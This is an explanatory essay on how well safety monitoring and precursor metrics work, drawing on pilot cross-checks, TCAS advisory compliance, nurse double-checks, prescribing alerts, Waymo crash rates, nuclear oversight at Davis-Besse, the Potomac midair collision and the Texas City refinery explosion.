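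Over 12 years, American accident investigators found that crew members had inadequately monitored or challenged each other in 84% of the major airline accidents attributed to crew error. A mistake that a monitor catches doesn't normally lead to an accident, so estimating how often monitoring works requires data from ordinary flights.

### What an observer in the cockpit cannot see

Berman could not tell whether a pilot had missed a mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet. These problems need different remedies, since better displays won't help a first officer who is reluctant to correct a captain. Earlier simulator research suggests that silence is common. Pilots most often said they hadn't challenged an error because they had seen it but thought it too minor to mention, and the second most common reason was that they hadn't noticed it.

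The observer also used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they had looked at a switch, although their eyes could have been pointing elsewhere. Only one observer could fit in the cockpit, so there was no second set of records to check his against. He was sometimes too busy writing to watch, and he spotted more deviations in the aircraft he knew best.

Mistakes that both Berman and the crew missed were never counted, which would make the catch rate look too high. The rate would look too low if pilots fixed slips before Berman saw them. The crews also knew he was there, and some of the captains, who flew 37 of the 60 flights, may have chosen to fly because he was watching. On a few flights he had to speak up. In one case the first officer had swapped the digits of a heading, and the captain, who was steering onto the runway, had not checked it.

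### How a collision-avoidance instruction works

Airliners carry a device called TCAS II that lets researchers avoid some of these problems, because it records when a pilot should have acted and radar shows what the aircraft did. The device detects the danger itself, and the pilot's job is to respond. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) describes how the pilot should respond.

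TCAS II tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If one looks likely to come too close, it first warns the pilots so they can look for it. If the danger grows, it issues an instruction, called a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The instruction is always vertical: climb, descend, level off, or keep within a range of vertical speeds. If both aircraft have the system, the two devices coordinate, so one crew might be told to climb and the other to descend.

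The pilot should start responding within five seconds, normally by disconnecting the autopilot, and accelerate the aircraft vertically at a quarter of gravity. A climb or descent usually has to reach 1,500 feet per minute. The crew must follow the instruction even if a controller has told them otherwise, though warnings of a stall or of terrain ahead take priority.

A collision over Überlingen, Germany, that killed 71 people in July 2002 shows why the rule about controllers matters. The system told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, but they obeyed a controller's instruction to descend. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, were already descending, as their own system had instructed. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) notes that aviation authorities decided the system's instructions should take precedence.

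IATA and EUROCONTROL estimate that TCAS II cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and say that the pilot's response affects how well it works more than any other single factor.

### How many pilots follow the instruction?

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, used twelve months of radar data from the busiest part of Europe to check whether pilots followed instructions from TCAS, the cockpit collision-avoidance system. They found 1,176 first instructions that lasted at least eight seconds, and could score 1,032 of them. Eight seconds after the instruction, pilots had followed it correctly in 391 cases, or 38%.

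This figure comes from what the study calls Method A, which compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed required. Some aircraft can't reach the required speed by then. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the system tells the pilot to level off. If the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, only three seconds remain to slow the climb, which is enough to reduce it by about 1,450 feet per minute. At the eight-second mark the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method A counts this as not following the instruction, even though the pilot responded as the system's designers expected.

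Method B checks whether the aircraft is changing speed as quickly as it should, allowing for the reaction time and the limit on acceleration.

| Instructions followed correctly | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Method B | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The choice of method matters most for the worst failures, which are responses opposite to the instruction. At eight seconds, Method A classed 34% of responses as opposite and Method B classed 1%. Method B classed another 31% as weak, meaning the pilot was changing speed in the right direction but not by enough, and 9% as no response. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may count too many responses as opposite.

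The lower figures had already spread before Method B was added. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the international associations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), repeated that 34% of pilots had manoeuvred the wrong way and called the trend alarming. FlightGlobal reported similar figures from the first edition. Most of those pilots were probably late rather than heading towards the other aircraft.

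The low rate for instructions to climb or descend is harder to explain away. At eight seconds, pilots correctly followed 22% of climb instructions and 25% of descent instructions under Method A, and 29% and 34% under Method B. Giving pilots more time made little difference, and the rate was still low among instructions that lasted 16 seconds.

### Why an instruction not followed may not be dangerous

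About 65% of the instructions were to level off. TCAS II typically issues one when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet beyond it. The system doesn't take into account that the pilot intends to stop at that altitude, so it predicts a collision. A pilot who ignores the instruction and levels off at the assigned altitude may pass the other aircraft at a safe distance.

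Michalski and Drozdowski measured the vertical distance between aircraft at their closest, in encounters where they came within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally. For one set of level-off instructions, the aircraft that Method A classed as moving the wrong way passed an average of 872 feet from the other aircraft, compared with 615 feet for those that followed the instruction. The two groups had only seven and six aircraft, and most of the "wrong way" responses were late ones by pilots who then levelled off, so the difference doesn't show that disobeying is safer.

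The results for climbs and descents are what we would expect if compliance helps. Pilots who followed a descend instruction passed 407 feet from the other aircraft on average, compared with 295 feet for those who responded too weakly and 60 feet for those who went the opposite way. One aircraft that didn't follow a climb instruction passed only 24 feet above or below the other aircraft. But the descent averages come from four, twelve and two cases, and nobody knows how close the aircraft would have come without the system. Michalski and Drozdowski accept that their study can't directly determine whether poor compliance makes flying less safe.

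They also did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Pilots often failed to follow climb and descend instructions even at high altitude. A common explanation is that pilots can see the other aircraft and judge that they will miss it, but that should happen more at low altitude, where aircraft close on each other more slowly.

### Nurses checking each other's medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. The second nurse is meant to work out the dose independently, without hearing the first nurse's answer, and then compare the two. Suppose each nurse would catch 80% of errors working alone. If their checks are independent, the pair will miss only 4% of errors. If the second nurse just agrees with the first, they will miss 20%, the same as one nurse.

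In a study published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared what the observers saw with the patients' records to find errors. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
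| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Double-check in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An auditor who asked only whether two nurses had checked the medicine would have found over 93% compliance, much as Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use of the surgical checklist.

Where the rule required a double-check, doses that two nurses had checked were not significantly less likely to contain an error. The best estimate was an 11% reduction in the odds, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Where the rule did not apply and nurses chose to double-check anyway, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a medicine is risky, or careful nurses may be more likely to choose to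 double-check. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether the procedure works when nurses follow it properly. But it gives good reason to doubt double-checking as hospitals practise it, which took an average of 6.4 minutes per dose.

A small randomised trial, published in 2018 by Douglass and colleagues, measured catch rates more directly. The researchers planted two errors in a simulated emergency and assigned nurses to check alone or in pairs. The wrong vial was found by 54% of single checkers and all of the pairs. Only 9% of single checkers and 33% of pairs found a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, even though they were taking part in an experiment. The difference for the wrong dose could have been due to chance, but a second nurse probably helps.

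### Prescribers and their alerts

Prescribing software can warn a doctor of an allergy, a duplicate drug or a dangerous combination, but the doctor can usually override the warning. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these alerts in 2006 and found that prescribers overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

As with collision avoidance, ignoring an alert may be the right decision. In a study published in 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts to American doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode 53% of them, and the researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. For instance, a patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. Doctors still overrode roughly a quarter of all alerts without a good reason. A hospital that knew only its override rate could not tell how much of it came from careless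 doctors and how much from useless alerts.

### Why monitors miss errors

Dismukes and Berman offer psychological explanations for what Berman saw, and admit that they are somewhat speculative. Several fit the hospital findings too.

Expectation is probably the most important reason monitors miss errors. A pilot who has found a switch in the right position a thousand times tends to see it there the next time. In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without properly looking, or gave an answer that was wrong. One captain looked at a switch that was off and said "On". A nurse who hears a colleague read out the dose before checking it also expects to see that dose.

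Because errors are rare, checks seldom find anything, and monitors increasingly expect to find nothing. Pilots feel the aircraft respond at once when they handle the controls badly, but usually nothing happens when they skip a check, so bad habits can develop without anyone noticing, including the pilot. Redundant safeguards make this worse because the next one usually compensates for whatever the monitor missed.

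Workload matters because monitoring is the easiest task to drop when pilots are busy. Air traffic controllers sometimes give instructions that leave an aircraft too high and too fast for a comfortable landing. The flying pilot then needs the most help, but the monitoring pilot is also busiest. Time pressure may matter less than people assume. Crews on late flights made no more deviations than others, but only 15 flights were late. Familiarity may help, since crews on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews.

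Attention alone does not easily explain the difference between captains and first officers. In simulators, captains tended to give commands when they saw a mistake, while first officers tended to hint. First officers were also less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. A first officer who mentions every trivial slip may make the cockpit tense, but one who waits for a serious mistake has to recognise it in time. A junior nurse who checks a senior colleague's work may face a similar choice.

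People also learn to ignore alarms when there are too many. If most alerts about drug combinations don't apply to the patient, a doctor who dismisses them quickly will usually be right. Pilots who are frequently told to level off when they were about to do so anyway may also learn to ignore the instruction, though Eurocontrol's data can't show this.

### Better training, fewer alarms or less reliance on people

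Dismukes and Berman doubted that telling pilots to try harder would help much. They suggested that pilots point at each switch as they check it, that airlines state exactly what the monitoring pilot should say, and that captains invite correction. Some captains already told first officers at the start of a flight that they expected to make mistakes and wanted to hear about them. The study did not test whether these ideas raised catch rates, though they seem sensible. Airlines had already begun to rename the "pilot not flying" the "monitoring pilot", and crews on those flights still missed most deviations.

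While the study was under way, one airline improved its approach checklist. The old version had made pilots stop partway through and wait for the right moment to tell the cabin crew to sit down, so they could easily forget the rest. Dismukes and Berman describe two other changes that could help pilots learn about their own lapses. Instructors can ask one pilot to make a deliberate mistake in the simulator to see if the other catches it, and at least two airlines had begun assessing monitoring during routine check flights.

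IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend that airlines review the flight data after every collision-avoidance instruction and, if the pilots' response fell short, go through an animation of the event with them. Without this feedback, pilots who passed the other aircraft safely would not know whether they had climbed fast enough.

Airbus has also tried to prevent unnecessary instructions. According to Airbus, after a crew responded wrongly to one while levelling off in 2003, French investigators recommended that manufacturers look at how their autopilots approach an assigned altitude. The company then developed a function that slows the climb or descent earlier when another aircraft is near. This should keep the alarm from sounding, so the function doesn't rely on pilots responding better.

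Airbus went further by letting the autopilot carry out the instruction. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, the manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds, and the autopilot returns the aircraft to the selected altitude once the danger has passed. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011) simulated automatic responses by all aircraft with the collision-avoidance system, not only Airbus aircraft. Safety improved significantly as long as the response began within four seconds, whether all or only half of the aircraft had the system. An autopilot that took five seconds would exceed that limit.

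Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews of its A350 and A380 aircraft left the autopilot on for 91% of TCAS instructions, based on more than 130,000 flights. This shows that pilots are willing to use the function, but not how accurately the aircraft flew the manoeuvres or whether they passed at a safer distance. Adoption was slow on older models. Just over 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had the function switched on, although some of the others already had the necessary equipment.

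Hospitals have tried a similar approach with prescribing. In a 2010 study, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in a control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, and the catch rate does not measure such delays.

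Pilots can override the automatic manoeuvre, an option that the prescribing block largely removed for prescribers. They must check that the autopilot reaches the required vertical speed, and take over if it does not. This means they are again monitoring a system that is nearly always right. They must also be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand in case the function is not working, and the training programmes that Airbus cites recommend practising the procedure at least once every three years.

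## Can results be counted when disasters are rare?

Ben Berman could record 899 deviations on 60 flights because pilots depart from procedure on every flight. Crashes are so rare that he could have observed flights for the rest of his life without learning whether monitoring prevents them. The National Academies point out that regulators still need a reasoned basis for choosing rules to prevent such rare events, even though people often scrutinise the rules only after an accident.

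### The rule of three

Suppose a chemical plant has the same chance, *p*, of exploding every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance that it goes *n* years without an explosion is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that such a record can't rule out, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of a record this clean:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

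Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if an event hasn't occurred in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. For a plant that has run for thirty years without an explosion, the upper bound is about 10% a year, so its record can't rule out a design that explodes once a decade. Ruling out a rate higher than one explosion in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years of operation without one.

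The 10% a year is an upper bound, so the plant may be far safer, but its owner needs other evidence to show it. Combining the records of a hundred similar plants would produce 3,000 plant-years in three decades, but the result would describe the average plant rather than any particular one. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, so a plant that replaces its control system has to start counting again, at least in part.

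A single accident loosens the bound. With one event in *n* trials, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

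| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The injury figures amount to about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Luck can't explain a gap that large, so any remaining doubt is about whether the comparison is fair.

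Waymo takes the human figures from police records and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury rate, because the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The human rate also varies between cities, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. The 82% reduction could therefore be wrong by several percentage points, but the human rate would have to be more than five times its true value for there to be no reduction at all.

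An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

Deaths are rarer, and at recent American rates, average drivers covering Waymo's distance would be expected to have about three. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the rate at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for the whole of 2025.

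Waymo does not publish deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. If there had been no deaths, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the death rate at 3 in 271.3 million miles, or 1.1 per 100 million, which is about the national average. Even that would barely begin to show that the cars kill fewer people. If there had been one death, Waymo would need about 465 million miles to show a rate below 1.02 per 100 million.

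The national rate is only a rough comparison for city taxis. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars. This difference matters because the 5.9 million crashes that American police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. Correcting for these differences could change the expected number of deaths, but hardly by enough to support a firm conclusion.

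Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, compared with an expected 58, so it would be surprising if deaths had not fallen too. There is also a causal reason to expect fewer deaths, since the company designed the cars not to speed and they can't get drunk or distracted. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

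Deaths have probably fallen, but this conclusion rests partly on the design and on simulations. A fleet that shares software also has a risk that human drivers don't, because a bad update could make many cars fail in the same way on the same day. Past miles would not have predicted such a failure. Waymo pools miles from all its software releases, as researchers often do with other car safety technology, but a new release starts with no miles of its own.

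Even with a crash record covering hundreds of millions of miles, Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using a set of tests and a safety case, which is an argument about the design. It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check both.

### What makes a precursor valid

The usual remedy for too few accidents is to count precursors, such as the cracked engine disks that aircraft inspectors look for. Precursors are useful because of a simple relationship:

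accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

If a plant has 200 gas leaks a year and one leak in 10,000 ignites, it will have an explosion about once every fifty years on average. Its operators can't wait that long to test a new valve, but they can see within a year or two whether the valve has halved the number of leaks.

Halving the number of leaks halves the risk of explosion only if the remaining leaks are, on average, as likely to ignite as the ones that were fixed. Managers might fix all the small leaks in the open air, which were unlikely to ignite, and leave the large ones next to the furnace. The count would fall by half, but the danger would hardly change. For the same reason, a good precursor has to be an event that can lead to the accident, and most everyday injuries on an oil platform don't lead to explosions.

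An incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a clearer example of a valid precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. But they found the valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor had been running at low power. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made much the same mistake for over two hours, and about half the reactor's core melted. The two events shared nearly every step and differed mainly in how soon someone noticed the open valve.

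America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has a programme that estimates how close events at reactors came to damaging the core. For each event, its analysts list the safeguards that were still working and calculate the chance that those would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. The commission can therefore learn from near misses, but the estimates depend on engineers having thought of every way the remaining safeguards could fail.

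### The Reactor Oversight Process

The commission also uses measurements to decide how closely to supervise each plant. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, plant owners report a set of performance indicators every quarter, and the commission gives each one a colour. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. Other indicators include leaks of cooling water and the reliability of backup equipment.

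Indicators can't cover everything, so the commission's inspectors also examine the plant. When they find a fault in how the company has run it, the commission estimates how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage and gives the finding a colour on the same scale. The commission uses separate criteria for findings about matters that don't affect that chance, such as emergency planning.

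| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Usual response to a single result |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The company fixes it, and routine inspections continue |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors return to check that the company has found the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant |
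| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A team examines the whole plant and its management |

Several white results in the same area of safety can trigger the same response as a yellow one. If performance becomes unacceptable, the commission can keep the plant shut.

The process is a fairly sensible combination of the two ways of judging safeguards. It counts results where there are enough of them and sends people to look where there are not. It also sets out in advance what will happen at each level, so a plant manager who has had seven emergency shutdowns can't easily persuade a friendly official that they don't matter.

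### Why Davis-Besse scored green

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse were repairing cracked nozzles in the reactor's lid when they found a large hole beside one of them. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

Until then, all the plant's performance indicators had been green, and it was getting the lightest level of supervision. The numbers may have been accurate. The corrosion did not cause any emergency shutdowns, so the plant had few of them. Its unexplained leakage of cooling water had risen but was still well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, so that indicator stayed green too.

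Staff had seen other signs. A photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits streaming down the lid, and filters inside the building kept clogging with boric acid and rust. The commission knew that nozzles at similar plants were cracking, and its staff had drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of 2001. But it then let the owner keep the plant running until mid-February.

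The commission eventually issued a red finding for the failure. Its precursor programme estimated a chance of about 6 in 1,000 that the lid and other defects at the plant would have led to core damage within a year, which was six times the programme's threshold for a significant precursor. The plant stayed shut for two years.

Emergency shutdowns are a reasonable precursor of accidents that start with a sudden fault, but a slow leak can lead to a burst lid without triggering a shutdown first. No other indicator covered that path well, so green indicators showed only that the plant was doing well on the paths somebody had chosen to measure. Inspection findings have a similar weakness, because a hole gets a colour rating only after somebody finds it.

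The commission is now revising the Reactor Oversight Process under an executive order of May 2025, which told it to rewrite its regulations and set a deadline of 18 months for the final rules. The revised process is meant to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. There is a reasonable case for fewer inspections at plants that have performed well for decades, since inspectors' time is expensive and most of what they find is minor. But Davis-Besse had good scores too, and people discovered the hole by working on the lid, not from the plant's indicators. If the commission cuts inspections, it should be cautious about using green indicators to justify the cuts.

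### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines flight from Wichita, operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the Potomac for a pilot's annual evaluation with night-vision goggles. The two collided over the river half a mile from the airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

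The helicopter was on Route 4, one of the FAA's published helicopter routes around the city. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress, National Transportation Safety Board chairwoman Jennifer Homendy says the board's analysis found that a helicopter flying over the east bank at the recommended maximum of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent to runway 33. The gap was smaller farther out over the water. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, but three pilots from the Army battalion told investigators they had assumed the route kept them separated.

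Controllers instead relied on visual separation. A controller tells a pilot about another aircraft, the pilot reports seeing it and asks to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller approves. Avoiding a collision then depends mainly on the pilot.

About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the jet's crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33. Two minutes before, with the aircraft 6.5 nautical miles apart, he told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33. Radio reception was poor, and the helicopter crew didn't hear the word "circling". Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark. The instructor on the helicopter reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved it.

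About twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the crew could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again reported seeing the jet. The helicopter crew never realised they were about to hit it, and the jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

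The other safeguards didn't make up for this. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned of traffic about twenty seconds before the collision, but when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, the system doesn't tell its pilots to climb or descend. An alert also sounded in the control tower. The same sound had been audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the previous half hour, and the board cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, as many as 12 aircraft at once, although the tower had enough staff to split the job.

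Looking out of the window is a weak safeguard even for careful pilots. An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves in the pilot's field of view, so it attracts little attention. Homendy cites a model based on test flights in which two aircraft approach each other at 120 knots in daylight. The chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before they would collide. Visual separation had worked so often that controllers and helicopter crews came to expect it to work, and the board concluded that their practices had drifted in ways that made a collision more likely.

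### How many close encounters were there?

Several systems had recorded airplanes and helicopters passing close to each other near the airport. The systems used different definitions, and the same event could appear in more than one of them.

| What was counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month, or about 15,200 |
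| Within 1,000 feet, helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
| Within 500 feet, helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Climb, descend or similar instructions from collision-avoidance systems | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Pilots' reports of close calls | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

The largest number in a list like this is the least informative, though news reports often lead with it. Two aircraft nearly a mile apart may be in no danger, and a busy airport with helicopter routes will have many such encounters. The 348 passes within 500 feet are much harder to dismiss as harmless.

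We also can't use the large count to estimate how likely a collision was. Over 39 months there were about 15,200 encounters and no collision, so the rule of three puts the chance that an encounter ends in a collision below about 1 in 5,000. At 390 encounters a month, that means at most one collision every 13 months. Applying the rule directly to the 39 months gives the same bound, because the number of encounters cancels out. A better estimate requires separate evidence about what turns an encounter into a collision.

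Passes within 500 feet were about one-twelfth as common as passes within 1,000 feet. If the number fell by the same factor each time the distance halved, there would have been about 30 passes within 250 feet, two or three within 125 feet, and 0.2 within about 60 feet, where aircraft of this size could touch. That works out to one collision every few decades. This estimate is crude, because the pattern may not hold at short distances and a pilot who sees the danger will turn away. But anyone with the radar data could have made it before the accident, and it would have been a good reason to move the route.

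### Why nobody acted on the data

The FAA had the radar data but had not used it to track close encounters. It also had an automated system for flagging risky events, which produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed these reports and classed none as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. Homendy explains that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules. Under visual separation, two aircraft could pass very close without breaking a rule, so reviewers checking for compliance missed the risk that the system had flagged.

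Other organisations had less information. PSA Airlines read its own pilots' reports but couldn't see the FAA's figures on how close aircraft were coming to each other. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, and pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know when they had set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system, but one that found out changed its procedures.

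A group of the airport's controllers had noticed the problem without any of these databases. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years and recalled hearing little about why it wasn't adopted. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, partly because it used that term for places on the ground. FAA managers were supposed to review the chart every year, but the agency could not produce records of any reviews.

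NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The board also faulted the FAA for failing to regularly review its routes and the available data, ignoring recommendations to reduce the risk, and relying too much on visual separation. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to make sure pilots understood the errors in their altimeters.

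This looks easier in hindsight than it was. The FAA collects data on many airports, and some equally alarming patterns will never lead to a crash. But the agency didn't make a defensible judgement that the risk at Washington was acceptable, because it had no agreed definition of a close encounter and couldn't tell whether 348 was a high number for an airport or whether the number was rising.

### What has happened to the recommendations

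The board made two urgent recommendations in March 2025. On the first, the FAA did more than the board had asked: it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts and restricted the use of certain runways during the remaining helicopter flights. The FAA agreed to work on the second, an alternative route for helicopters, but the board still listed that recommendation as open in its final analysis.

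In January 2026 the board issued 50 more recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army. In one, it asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of where they happen. The next month Homendy told senators that the FAA was starting to evaluate its data but had not developed a simple definition of a close call, as FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026) reports. A Department of Transportation spokesperson replied that the FAA had acted immediately on the urgent recommendations and would consider the others diligently.

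Progress since then has been slow. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) said on 27 July that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps. She credited Congress with taking up many of the recommendations, but it had left for its August recess without passing a final bill.

### When can precursors replace accidents?

Precursors are better evidence that a safeguard is failing than that it is working. When aircraft had passed within 500 feet of each other hundreds of times on a route, the FAA did not need to know the exact chance of a collision to see that something was wrong. One kind of precursor is enough to justify action if it happens often and could plausibly lead to disaster, especially when the remedy is as simple as moving a line on a chart.

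Showing that a system is safe requires identifying every important path to an accident, finding a precursor on each, and estimating how often those precursors turn into accidents. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had good figures, but nobody was measuring one of the paths to an accident. Inspectors and critics of a safety case can help by looking for missing paths, which counting will not reveal.

Comparing two versions of a safeguard falls between these. If a new helicopter route cuts passes within 500 feet by 90%, and the remaining passes are no more dangerous than the old ones, the new route is very probably safer, and the FAA could find this out in months. It should record those passes by radar, because voluntary reports also depend on whether pilots notice an encounter and choose to report it. If reported close calls halved after a training course, that would be much weaker evidence of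 improved safety, since pilots might just be reporting fewer of them.

Someone also has to be required to act on precursors. The nuclear commission decided in advance what it would do after a fourth or a seventh emergency shutdown, but the FAA had not set a number of close passes over the Potomac that would require action. Fixed thresholds make a count harder to ignore, though they also give the people whose incidents are counted a reason to keep it low.

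## Do outcome targets distort what they measure?

Critics of outcome targets expect that wherever pay, reputation or a licence depends on a count of harms, people may lower the count without reducing the danger. A company can reward staff for preventing the wrong harm, and staff can change what they record or choose cases that improve their results without improving their work.

### The injury rate at Texas City

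On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a tower that separated liquid hydrocarbons. They pumped liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the liquid level falling, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers. According to Insurance Journal (2012), contract workers had just returned to the trailers from a lunch celebrating the site's injury record.

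*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, reports that a BP refinery's bonus scheme was based 50% on cost and 10% on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the scheme's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, the yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. That rate leaves out deaths. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, and BP still raised the site's bonuses.

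In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive. But leaks and other losses of containment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Both trends could be real because, as on offshore platforms, everyday injuries and explosions have different causes. Falls, cuts and strains depend on how people climb, lift and carry. Equipment can deteriorate for years while the injury rate improves, because a fault such as a broken gauge injures nobody until the tower overflows.

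CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists other sites that had major accidents despite low injury rates. One was a Tesoro refinery in Washington state, where seven workers died a few weeks after it won a national safety award. Later the same month, executives were aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig partly to celebrate its low injury rate when an explosion killed 11 people. Investigators knew about these sites because of their accidents, and many sites with low injury rates never have one. The list therefore shows that a low injury rate is poor reassurance, but not that it is a bad sign.

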